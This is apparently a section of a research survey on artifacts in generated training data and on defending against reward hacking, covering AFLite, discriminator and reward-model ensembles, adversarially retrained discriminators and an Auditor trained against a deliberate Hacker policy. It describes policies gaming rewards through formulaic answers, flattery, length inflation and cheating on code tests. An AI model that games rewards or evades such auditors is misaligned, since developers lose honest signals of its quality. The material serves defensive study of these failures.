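AFLite removes predictable examples whether they are predictable because of an artifact or because they are easy. It removed a sound pair from SNLI whose premise described a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand and whose hypothesis was "A man smiles". Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may discard genuinely easy examples, and the drop in human accuracy from 88.1 to 77.8 per cent fits this. Wrong labels may also contribute, because mislabelled examples are hard to predict and the filter tends to keep them.

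Losing data can hurt a model more than the artifacts did. An image classifier trained on the 40 per cent of ImageNet that AFLite kept scored 10.4 per cent on a set of unusual photographs. A classifier trained on a random 40 per cent scored 8.5 per cent, and one trained on the whole dataset scored 20.6 per cent.

Generated data makes this problem worse, because a generator can repeat a cue in nearly every example. In the 10,000 "Actually" pairs, the opening word points to the honest answer in about 9,310 and to the flattering one in only 10. A filter would have to remove about 9,300 pairs with good labels to make the opening useless as a cue. Swapping some of the openings would do this without removing any pairs. In Curci and colleagues' maths data, formatting alone separated chosen from rejected responses for one pair of generators, so a filter would have to remove almost all the examples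 from those generators.

A second objection is that the filter targets the weaknesses of the model that supplies the embeddings. On SNLI data filtered with BERT's embeddings, RoBERTa scored 9.6 points higher than BERT. On data filtered with RoBERTa's embeddings, the lead was 5.6 points. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran AFLite with 18 models and found that stronger models produced harder test sets. In smaller experiments on datasets that people had written to fool a particular model, that model's score fell disproportionately.

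A later model may also find cues that the filtering model missed. When WinoGrande appeared, the best model scored 79.1 per cent and people scored 94.0. According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), a system later reached 91.2 per cent "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". *WinoWhat* (2025) reports 87.5 per cent for GPT-4. We can't tell from these scores whether the later models used leftover cues or had become better at the task, and the filter was meant to remove that uncertainty.

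If the developer knows which cues matter, a targeted filter may work better. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) compared AFLite with an audit of six surface cues in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of true and false answers. When each method left 476 pairs, a classifier using surface cues had an AUROC of 0.603 on the pairs AFLite kept and 0.528 on those the audit kept, where 0.5 is chance. This comparison is biased towards the audit, because the classifier uses the cues that the audit removes. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) applied a targeted filter to generated data. Its method adds examples in batches and rejects any that contain a feature already too strongly associated with the example's label. The method also uses the rejected examples to fine-tune the generator, so less data is discarded in the long run if the generator learns to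 avoid producing such examples.

### Training beside a model that knows only the shortcut

Instead of removing predictable examples, a developer can keep them and reduce what the main model gains by learning the shortcut. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a deliberately limited model that sees only the suspected shortcut. They then freeze it and train the main model as its partner. If the limited model gives the possible answers the probabilities $b$ and the main model gives them $p$, the loss uses the combination

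$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(\log p + \log b)$$

Only the main model changes during this training, and the developer later uses it alone. Where the shortcut already gives the right answer, the combined prediction is good, so training does little to teach the main model the shortcut too. The tendency of an easy cue to displace a harder rule is useful here because the limited model learns the cue.

Combining the models on the "Actually" pairs means adding their reward margins. When only the honest answer opens with the word, a model that sees just that word should favour the honest answer by odds of about 931 to 1, a margin of 6.8. Each such pair therefore pushes the main model with a strength of about 0.001 at the start, instead of 0.5, which adds up to about 10 over 9,310 pairs. The 10 pairs where the word points the wrong way each push with a strength of almost 1 in the opposite direction,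 so the total push towards "Actually" is zero. The push towards honesty does not cancel, but nearly all of it comes from the 680 pairs with matching openings. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the method effectively reduces the amount of training data. In this example, the main model learns from about as many pairs as it would with a filter.

The simple product also assumes that the shortcut and the rest of the example are independent once the label is known. Clark and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by adding a second token that revealed when the planted cue was reliable. The main model then overcorrected, assigning a probability of 22.5 per cent to the answer the cue indicated when the correct probability was one third. To prevent this, they let the main model learn how much weight to give the limited model on each example. The main model sometimes set that weight to nearly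 zero and learned the shortcut itself, so they added a penalty to keep the limited model's influence up. The table shows scores on test sets where the shortcut fails.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Simple product | Learned weight with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference with a planted label token | 69.4 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| HANS, using BERT | 62.4 | 67.9 | 66.2 |
| Questions about images, with the usual answers changed | 39.2 | 39.9 | 52.1 |
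| Reading comprehension with a distracting sentence | 42.5 | 47.2 | 51.8 |

These gains usually came with lower scores on ordinary test data. In reading comprehension, the last method lowered that score from 80.6 to 75.9. Clark and colleagues chose the strength of this method's penalty using the test sets, so its results look somewhat better than they should. On HANS, giving less weight to examples that the limited model got right worked better than either method, with a score of 69.2.

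All of this requires knowing the shortcut beforehand. For preference pairs, a style classifier like the one Curci and colleagues trained could serve as the limited model, and a developer could add others for opening words or length. A discriminator that reads the whole response would be a poor choice, because it may partly judge quality, and the main model would then learn to ignore quality too.

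### Combining scores in a reward

Training against several discriminators comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce images that a discriminator can't distinguish from real ones, while the discriminator keeps learning to tell them apart. Durugkar, Gemp and Mahadevan (2016), in *Generative Multi-Adversarial Networks*, used several discriminators and reported better images in a fraction of the training steps. The generator can train against the average of the discriminators or against whichever is currently best (*Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders*, 2021). *Dropout-GAN* (2018) uses a random subset of the discriminators for each batch, so that the generator can't succeed by fooling a fixed few. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) describes a design with two discriminators, one that favours real data and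 one that favours generated data, which is meant to stop the generator from producing only a few kinds of image.

For a language model, the combined score can be one term in the reward, next to a score for the task itself. Let $D_1,\dots,D_k$ be the probabilities that $k$ discriminators give to an output being real. Three ways to combine them are

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_j D_j, \qquad \text{minimum} = \min_j D_j, \qquad \text{penalised mean} = \text{mean} - \lambda\cdot\text{SD}$$

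where SD is the standard deviation of the scores and $\lambda$ sets how heavily disagreement counts. The table applies them to invented scores from five discriminators, with $\lambda = 1$.

| Output | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fools one discriminator | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Fools none, slightly more natural | 0.3 from all five | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
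| Real text, one false alarm | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Fools all five | 0.95 from all five | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The mean ranks the first output above the second, so a policy could raise its reward by finding one discriminator's blind spot. The minimum and the penalised mean both rank the second higher. But the minimum depends only on the strictest discriminator, even when that discriminator is wrong, and it ranks the real text in the third row last. It also requires all the scores to be on the same scale, since a discriminator that always gives low scores would otherwise set every reward. The penalised mean ranks the real text above the first two outputs, but lowering a score can raise the reward. If the fifth discriminator lowered its score for the first output to 0.2, like the others, the reward would rise from 0.05 to 0.2.

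None of these rules helps with the last row. When all five discriminators share a blind spot, they all give the output a high score, so the minimum is high and there is no disagreement to penalise. How quickly a policy finds such outputs can't be worked out from the formula alone, because it depends on training against the ensemble.

### Why difference matters more than number

Suppose each discriminator's error has variance $s^2$ and the errors of any two have correlation $r$. The sum of $k$ errors has variance $ks^2 + k(k-1)rs^2$. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of their average:

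$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right)$$

With five members, the variance of the averaged error is $0.2s^2$ if the errors are unrelated, but $0.84s^2$ if their correlation is 0.8. Going from five members to fifty at that correlation only lowers the variance to about $0.80s^2$. Two members with unrelated errors do better, with a variance of $0.5s^2$, than any number of members with a correlation of 0.8. A developer with one good discriminator therefore gains more from adding a second that works differently than from adding many copies. The formula doesn't cover errors that every member makes in the same direction on average, and averaging doesn't remove them.

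*Two-Token Features and Small-Large Ensembles for VLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) motivates its design with a related identity from the 1990s. For squared error, an ensemble's gain over its average member equals the members' disagreement. The output in the first row of the table is generated, so the right score is 0. The members' average squared error is 0.2125, and the squared error of their mean is 0.35², or 0.1225. The gain of 0.09 is the variance of the five scores. In the last row, the gain is zero.

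Disagreement between discriminators is useful only if they are also reasonably accurate. *LLM-as-a-Discriminator* (2026) tested whether language models could spot synthetic records among real ones. On one dataset, Gemini detected all the records from two of the generating methods, while a small LLaMA model detected none because it tended to call everything real. On the other dataset, the pattern was reversed. The two models disagree, but a discriminator that always answers "real" only dilutes the other's score. Most of the planned trials failed for technical reasons, and some results are based on as few as nine trials, so the study shows that discriminators can differ sharply but not how often they do.

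### How to make the members differ

The GAN designs don't guarantee that the discriminators will use different cues. *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) describes each discriminator as optimizing its own objective without cooperating with the others, so they may all end up using the same cue.

Training each member on a different random sample of the data is the easiest way to make the members differ, but probably the least effective, because samples from one generator contain the same artifacts. Giving each member examples from different generators should do more. Each member can also be given different features, such as only the formatting, only the opening or only the order of topics. A language model acting as a judge can be restricted through its prompt. The prompt in *Fence* (2026), for example, tells the judge to look only at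 language patterns, coherence and fluency, and not to treat factual errors as signs of synthetic data. A judge may not follow such instructions, whereas a classifier that never receives the facts can't use them. Members can also start from differently pretrained models, though models from different developers may share training data and miss the same artifacts.

These methods allow ensemble members to differ but don't force them to. According to Shah and colleagues' work on simplicity bias, networks that start from different random weights still tend to learn the same easy feature. Two methods published in 2022 therefore train the members to disagree.

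Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, illustrate the problem with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier could learn the animal or the background, and the labelled pictures can't show which is right. Their method also uses unlabelled pictures from the setting where the classifier will have to work, which may include cows in the desert. One network has two outputs, called heads. Both learn to label the training pictures correctly, while a second term in the loss makes their predictions on the unlabelled pictures statistically independent:

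$$\text{KL}\big(P(\hat{y}_1,\hat{y}_2)\,\big\|\,P(\hat{y}_1)P(\hat{y}_2)\big)$$

The mutual information between two heads' predictions is zero when knowing one prediction reveals nothing about the other. Lee and colleagues aim for independence rather than maximum disagreement because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another would be using the same feature. They then choose which head to keep by labelling a few of the pictures on which the heads differ most.

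They tested this on photographs of birds in which the background perfectly predicted the class during training. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 34.8 per cent for an ordinary ensemble of two and 82.4 per cent for the disagreeing heads. Using labels to choose the better member of the ordinary ensemble raised its score only to 36.0 per cent, so the difference came from the disagreement, not the extra labels. But on photographs of faces where the shortcut was imperfect, the disagreeing heads scored 55.0 per cent, compared with 81.1 per cent for an earlier method that the researchers had tuned with knowledge of the groups.

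Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train the members one after another. The first learns in the usual way, and the second must fit the training labels while contradicting the first on unlabelled data. For two classes, the added loss on an unlabelled example is

$$-\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two members give to each class. On handwritten digits whose colour perfectly predicted the digit in training, accuracy with random colours rose from 12.3 to 90.2 per cent. On tumour images from a new hospital, it rose from 80.3 to 93.1 per cent with unlabelled images from that hospital, and to 88.8 with images from a different one. On everyday objects in several visual styles, it hardly changed. These figures are for the better of two members, so they also depend on choosing the right one.

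The choice of unlabelled data is the main weakness of both methods. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that neither loss is always best and that results depend heavily on how often the shortcut still predicts the label in the unlabelled data. If the shortcut is right half the time there, for example, a member that has learned the intended rule will be independent of the shortcut but won't always contradict it, so the loss that rewards contradiction pushes the member to disagree with the shortcut too often.

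Pagliardini and colleagues also warn that unlabelled data can introduce a new shortcut if it is easy to distinguish from the training data. This is a serious risk with synthetic data, for example when the labelled pairs are generated and the unlabelled ones come from real users. The second member could then satisfy both parts of the loss by copying the first on anything that looks generated and contradicting it on anything that looks real. It would have learned to tell the two sources apart without learning anything about honesty. Adding generated pairs with swapped openings to the unlabelled data would make this harder, because the second member would have to disagree on some generated text too.

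Disagreement between discriminators can be useful even without choosing one of them. When Pagliardini and colleagues tested their ensembles on images of unfamiliar objects, most of the combined probabilities were below 0.7, while many from ordinary ensembles were above 0.9. A penalised mean could therefore lower the reward for unfamiliar outputs, although the study tested classifiers, not rewards.

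### The nearest thing to a direct test

The closest test of a discriminator ensemble on artifacts of generated text predates AFLite. *SWAG* (2018) is a set of multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. The right answer is the real next caption, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. As *HellaSwag* (2019) explains, the researchers generated far more wrong endings than they needed. They repeatedly split the questions at random and trained an ensemble on one part to tell real endings from generated ones. In the other part, they replaced the generated endings that the ensemble recognised most easily. People then removed wrong endings that seemed realistic.

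The ensemble had four small models that classified text by style. One used length and how predictable a language model found the text, another used averaged word embeddings, and a third used short sequences of words. Over the rounds, the ensemble's accuracy fell from 60 per cent to nearly chance. The whole ensemble could still detect endings that fooled the first model alone, and accuracy dropped substantially only after the researchers added the other models to the filter. This is direct evidence that discriminators with different inputs catch different artifacts in generated text.

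But success was measured by whether the endings fooled the ensemble itself, and endings that fool four small models may not fool a stronger one. Every wrong ending was still machine-written and every right one was real, so any remaining cue to an ending's source predicted the answer. Sakaguchi and colleagues give this risk as a reason that AFLite filters existing examples instead of generating new ones.

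None of these studies, including SWAG, trained a language model on generated preference pairs or tasks, with and without an ensemble of discriminators, and then measured how much it relied on artifacts. There may be no published experiment that does this.

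## Do discriminators hold up when a model is optimised against them?

A discriminator's accuracy on a fixed dataset is a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward, because optimisation changes the outputs it has to score. Suppose a discriminator recognises 99 per cent of a policy's outputs as generated but gives its highest scores to the other 1 per cent, which share some odd feature. If a developer samples several outputs for each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, the kept output has the odd feature 15 per cent of the time with 16 samples, 63 per cent with 100 and 99 per cent with 500. With 500 samples, the same discriminator's accuracy on the kept outputs is therefore below 1 per cent.

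This procedure, best-of-n sampling, can only select from outputs the policy already produces. Reinforcement learning can do more damage because each update also changes what the policy produces next.

Scorers with similar accuracy can also reward different responses. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models at each of three sizes for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering chat requests and writing factually accurate summaries. Within each group of 25, the standard deviation of accuracy on held-out data was at most 1.2 percentage points. But for the Reddit summaries and the chat requests, two reward models with different pretraining gave their highest scores to different responses out of 16 more than half the time. Agreement fell further when the responses came from a policy trained against one of the models.

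### How far the evidence carries over

Most experiments of this kind use a reward model, or a language model that judges answers, rather than a discriminator that tells generated text from real text. All three share a basic weakness, because they learn from a limited set of examples and a policy can move to outputs unlike any of them. A reward model is also effectively a discriminator if it is trained on pairs where one model wrote every chosen response and another wrote every rejected one, as in Curci and colleagues' single-pair data.

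Discriminators are easier to retrain than preference models. The developer always knows which outputs the policy wrote, so labelling them takes almost no work, whereas a new preference label requires someone to compare two responses. Exploitation of discriminators in general also has a limit, because a policy can fool every possible discriminator only by matching the distribution of the real data. But it can fool a particular discriminator long before that. Text that looks real can also be wrong, so a discriminator can't replace a reward for doing the task.

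### Fixed ensembles

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran what they describe as the first study of ensembles as a defence when fine-tuning language models on preferences. They treated a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true reward and trained smaller ones, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences. The five members of each ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in the starting weights of their scoring layer and the order of the examples. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25 per cent of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

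The experiments tested for over-optimisation, in which the true reward starts to fall while the measured reward keeps rising. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles raised the final true reward by up to about 30 per cent over the average single model, and by up to about 75 per cent when some labels were wrong. Using the ensemble's lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement between its models, prevented over-optimisation altogether, but using the mean score did not when some labels were wrong.

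In reinforcement learning, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising disagreement among its members reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the starting model eliminated it, with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times as large, which made the policy considerably worse. These results may overstate how well ensembles handle artifacts, because the flipped labels were random. An artifact of generated data can be on the same side of nearly every pair, and all five members would learn it if they were trained on the same pairs.

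Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each size, with different random seeds, and fine-tuned each copy five times, so they could compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. They used the largest of these reward models to choose among sampled Reddit summaries. A still larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the original policy 85.3 per cent of the time when a single model made the choice, on average, 87.3 per cent when an ensemble with shared pretraining did, and 90 per cent when an ensemble with different pretraining did.

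In reinforcement learning, they trained policies with stronger and weaker penalties for drifting from the starting policy. With a single reward model or an ensemble with shared pretraining, the larger model often gave lower scores to the policies that had drifted furthest. With an ensemble of differently pretrained models, this happened only when those models were the smallest size. But the larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it probably shared some of the reward models' errors. PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data, rated responses from policies that had drifted further as worse in more cases. A developer who trains a policy against discriminators should therefore be wary of checking the result with another discriminator trained on the same examples.

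Every member of the ensemble overrated some of the same habits. After the policy was trained on chat requests, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8 per cent of the responses in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

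The lists in particular suggest that balancing the data may not prevent such problems. They were about equally common in preferred and rejected responses, so a rule that always picked the response with a list would have been right about half the time, though lists may still have predicted the label for some kinds of prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles usually estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can therefore move to outputs where every member makes the same mistake. In their experiments, the rule for combining scores made little difference, though taking the lowest score generally did worse than taking the mean.

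Pretraining several models from scratch takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tried a design that needs less, one reward model with three scoring heads. It achieved a true reward similar to that of three separate models and needed one epoch of training instead of three. However, the heads share their pretraining and nearly all their weights. If shared pretraining leads to shared errors, as the T5 results suggest, this design reduces the diversity that makes an ensemble useful.

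### Four evaluators from different model families

Models from different developers should differ more than copies of T5 with different random seeds. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested such a group on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters without using the correct answers. The reward for each solution was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator assigned to "Yes" when given the solution followed by the question "Is the answer correct?"

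When the policy evaluated its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 per cent, nearly as high as when it was trained on the true answers. But when training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with some repeating the final answer many times and others containing empty justifications such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

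The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy again fell late in training as the reward rose. The policy had found templates that most of the evaluators accepted.

Combining the scores differently might not have helped much, because averaging logarithms already gives a lot of weight to a single very low score. If three evaluators assign "Yes" a probability of 0.95 and the fourth assigns it 0.01, the ordinary mean is 0.72, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of only 0.30. The reward could hardly have stayed high if one evaluator had given the templates such a low score.

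Still, the four evaluators were less independent than their origins suggest. One was the policy itself, and all four answered the same question about the same text. A tendency to agree with confident claims would affect them all, and Rentschler and Roberts suspect the policy exploited one. Evaluators asked different questions, or shown only part of the solution, might have shared fewer errors.

Giving the evaluator a few correct answers worked much better than adding evaluators. In runs where the policy was its own evaluator, including the correct answer in 10 per cent of the evaluator's prompts kept accuracy stable, and including it in 1 per cent led to only a slight decline. Rentschler and Roberts think this keeps the evaluator's standard of correctness from drifting.

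The form of the reward may also help explain why so few answers were enough. Suppose an evaluator that can see the correct answer gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99 for a right solution and 0.001 for a wrong one. The rewards then differ by 6.9. If an evaluator that can't see the answer gives "Yes" a probability between 0.97 and 0.99 for every solution, the rewards differ by at most 0.02. Rentschler and Roberts did not rescale the rewards within each group of attempts, so the few problems with known answers could have had more influence late in training than all the others together.

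The self-evaluation runs also show that a scorer can change during training without getting better at catching the policy. The evaluator shared the policy's weights, so it changed at every update, but it got no training signal about which solutions had fooled it. In the shorter runs, freezing the evaluator made little difference.

### Retraining the discriminator

A discriminator can learn from being fooled, because the developer knows which outputs came from the policy. The adversarial loop, adapted from GANs, repeats these steps:

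1. The policy writes several responses to a prompt.
2. The discriminator scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.
3. The developer pairs each response with a target response to the same prompt, written by a person or by a model the policy should imitate. The discriminator then learns to score the target higher.

The discriminator's loss is the same as a reward model's, with the target as the chosen response and the policy's output as the rejected one. For this loss, the best possible score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

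$$D^{*}(x,y) = \log\frac{P_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{policy}}(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The score of a habit therefore drops as the policy overuses it. If 8 per cent of target responses contain lists but 50 per cent of the policy's do, a discriminator that looked only at lists would ideally give a response with a list log(0.08/0.5), or −1.8, and one without a list log(0.92/0.5), or +0.6. A frozen reward model that overrated lists would go on overrating them.

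Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) used this loop in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* to train small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat. They collected its responses to 200,000 prompts from a dataset of chatbot conversations. Each policy first learned to reproduce these responses for one epoch, while a discriminator built from a copy of the same model learned to tell the policy's responses from GPT-5-Chat's. The adversarial loop then ran for two epochs.

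For comparison, Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator for two epochs on the outputs of a fixed policy, then froze it and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the policy was reward hacking, with responses of up to 1,300 tokens, whereas GPT-5-Chat's responses to the main test prompts averaged 329 tokens. With the jointly trained discriminator, they report stable training over thousands of steps and no sign of reward hacking.

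The paper's own length figures suggest a milder conclusion. The table shows average response length and GPT-4o's quality score on the main test set, where GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7.

| Policy | Tokens before training | Tokens after imitation only | Tokens after adversarial training | Score after imitation only | Score after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 339 | 318 | 438 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
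| Qwen2.5-7B | 345 | 320 | 414 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 322 | 319 | 439 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 334 | 329 | 372 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 329 | 320 | 395 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

After adversarial training, every policy wrote responses 13 to 33 per cent longer than GPT-5-Chat's, and longer than its own before training. Ye and colleagues chose which version of each policy to report partly by whether its responses were an acceptable length. They attribute the lengths to habits the policies already had. This explanation fits the Vicuna test set better than the main one, because the Qwen models' response lengths changed by at most 5 per cent on Vicuna. The retrained discriminator clearly prevented the runaway growth in length, but some drift may have remained. The evidence for the quality gains doesn't come only from GPT-4o, since human raters also preferred the adversarially trained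 policies in most comparisons.

GPT-5-Chat generated the target responses in this study, so a policy that fooled the discriminator completely would have acquired GPT-5-Chat's artifacts along with its abilities. But the adversarially trained policy shared fewer short phrases with GPT-5-Chat than the policy trained by imitation did, so it seems to have copied less of the wording.

### What a retrained discriminator forgets

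A discriminator trained only on the policy's latest outputs can lose the ability to detect earlier exploits. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, illustrate this with a policy that first invents facts and then, after an update, mostly refuses to answer. The discriminator's new training examples are nearly all refusals, so it learns little more about invented facts. The policy could later return to inventing them and earn a high reward.

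As a remedy, they keep a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons and draw half of each discriminator batch from it. Each comparison contains a prompt, GPT-5-Chat's response and an older response from the policy. The policy still learns only from its new responses. The old responses make the discriminator less sensitive to sudden changes in the policy, but they do not accurately reflect the policy's current behaviour. According to their analysis, the pool improves the reward if it reduces random error by more than the square of the bias it introduces.

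They compared this with Ye and colleagues' method using two policies, three judge models and four test sets. The pool had a better average score in all 24 combinations, with gains of 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points averaged over the test sets. The 24 results are not independent, because the judges scored the same responses. The averages also cover only three training runs per method for each policy.

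In one run, the researchers also tracked how often the discriminator scored GPT-5-Chat's response above the policy's newest one. This accuracy fell below 50 per cent six times without the pool and once with it. At those points, the discriminator briefly scored the policy's response higher more often than not. Average accuracy was about 90 per cent in both cases, so the policies remained easy to recognise for most of training. A high reward in this loop means that a response looks more like the target than the policy's other attempts do, but it may still be easy to tell from the target.

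The pool holds only about 16 steps of history in a run of 748, so the discriminator could still forget an exploit that the policy abandoned earlier. Ma and colleagues measured response quality, not whether old exploits returned, so the evidence that forgetting caused the lower scores is indirect.

### A realism score alongside the task reward

The discriminators in the distillation experiments provided the whole reward. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, instead added a discriminator to a task reward. Their policy accompanies a live melody with chords, without knowing which notes will come next. The task reward came mainly from an ensemble of models that scored how well the chords fitted the melody. Some models used the full music and others only the rhythm, with two random seeds for each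 type.

Policies trained on this reward alone learned to repeat a few simple chords that fit almost anything. Neither a penalty for drifting from a reference model nor a rule against repeating a chord too often solved the problem. Wu, Brade and colleagues then trained a discriminator to distinguish the policy's chord sequences from those in collections of real songs. Its input included only the chords, so its score did not measure whether they suited the melody. The discriminator gave repetitive chords a low realism score, while the task reward was low for realistic chords that did not suit the melody.

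In simulations, adding the discriminator restored much of the variety without making the chords fit the melody any worse. Removing only the discriminator brought the repetition back. This is good evidence that a retrained discriminator can correct a failure that a fixed ensemble missed. Twelve experienced musicians also rated the new system significantly higher than an earlier one for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had. One complained that the earlier system "just keeps giving me the same two chords". But the earlier system had also learned from less data and had no separate bonus for varied output, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the discriminator.

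### Training an auditor against a deliberate exploiter

A developer can also look for exploits before the real training begins. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a policy called the Hacker learns to get high scores from a frozen reward model, while a classifier called the Auditor learns to recognise the Hacker's exploits. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations rather than the text. It also trains on older exploits that it still misclassifies, which serves the same purpose as Ma and colleagues' pool.

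Not every high-scoring response from the Hacker is an exploit, so the researchers select training examples with the score

$$S = (1-C)\cdot G$$

$G$ measures how far the response's reward exceeds that of the preferred response in the dataset. $C$ measures whether, in the reward model's activations, the response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred response does. A high $S$ therefore means that a response earns an unusually high reward and differs from the rejected response in an unusual direction.

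In the second stage, a new policy trains on the reward $R \cdot A^{\gamma}$, where $R$ is the reward model's score, $A$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine, and $\gamma$ sets the severity of the penalty. On a test set of high-scoring responses, $A$ averaged 0.89 for genuine ones and 0.21 for exploits. With $\gamma = 2$, responses with those values would keep 79 and 4 per cent of their reward. The rule works only with positive rewards, because multiplying a negative reward by a number between 0 and 1 would raise it.

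Beigi and colleagues compared their method with several others on flattery, long-windedness and cheating on programming tests. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Adv-RM is an adversarially trained reward model from Bukharin and colleagues (2025). Beigi and colleagues say it is retrained on generated examples on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees.

| Training | Flattery rate | Helpfulness | Response length (tokens) | Cheating on code |
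|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| Single reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| Ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

The ensemble again reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's outputs did better, and the Auditor did better still. According to Beigi and colleagues, Adv-RM misses exploits caused by biases in the training data because its reward models share those biases, so they don't disagree.

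The Auditor stays frozen in the second stage, which seems risky given what happened with Ye and colleagues' frozen discriminator. Beigi and colleagues argue that the Auditor can withstand ordinary training because it has already faced a Hacker trying to evade it. But the policy's reward rises with the Auditor's score, so the policy also benefits from evading it. The policy still cheated on 18.4 per cent of programming tasks, compared with 3.8 per cent before reinforcement learning.

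An Auditor trained on one kind of exploit doesn't reliably detect others. Its AUROC was 0.75 to 0.77 when it was trained on flattery and tested on long-windedness, or the reverse, but only 0.55 to 0.62 when either the training or the test exploits involved code.

The method would also have trouble with label-linked artifacts. In the "Actually" pairs, nearly all the preferred responses open with that word. These responses serve as the Auditor's examples of genuine quality, so it would be unlikely to treat the word as a sign of exploitation. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that faults in the preference data itself may require other methods.

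### The costs of retraining

Adversarial training is harder to keep stable than training on a fixed reward. If the discriminator learns too quickly, it gives all the policy's outputs low scores, which provide little guidance on how to improve. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, using a larger discriminator lowered the quality score from 48.9 to 47.8 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy and from 50.8 to 50.5 for the 7-billion-parameter one. Skipping the discriminator's initial training lowered the 7-billion-parameter policy's score to 49.0, slightly below its score with imitation alone.

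To control the balance between the discriminator and the policy, Wu, Brade and colleagues updated the discriminator once for every five policy updates during the first 200 steps. After that, they updated it only when the policy's recent realism reward averaged more than 1.0, which corresponds to a realism probability of about 63 per cent. Beigi and colleagues used a similar rule for the Auditor. Such schedules add settings that a developer has to tune.

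The same response can also earn different rewards at different points in training, so a rising or falling reward curve no longer shows whether the policy is improving. The developer needs a measure of progress that doesn't depend on the discriminator.

The most serious drawback of using discriminators for synthetic data may be that they need target examples. Ye and colleagues could get theirs from another model, and Wu, Brade and colleagues had collections of songs. But developers often generate data because they have few real examples, such as of dangerous situations for safety tests. If the target examples are also generated, the discriminator will push the policy towards the generator's artifacts. If they are real but cover different topics, the discriminator can learn to recognise the topic instead.

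### Fixed ensembles compared with retrained discriminators

A fixed ensemble works from the first training step and doesn't need new examples. It handles errors that only some members make, but it can't correct an error they all share. A retrained discriminator can correct a shared error once the policy exploits it, because the exploit then appears in the discriminator's training data. However, the policy may already have learned the exploit by then, and retraining helps only if the discriminator can distinguish the exploit from the target responses. The evidence favours retraining for long training runs, where shared errors were the main problem.

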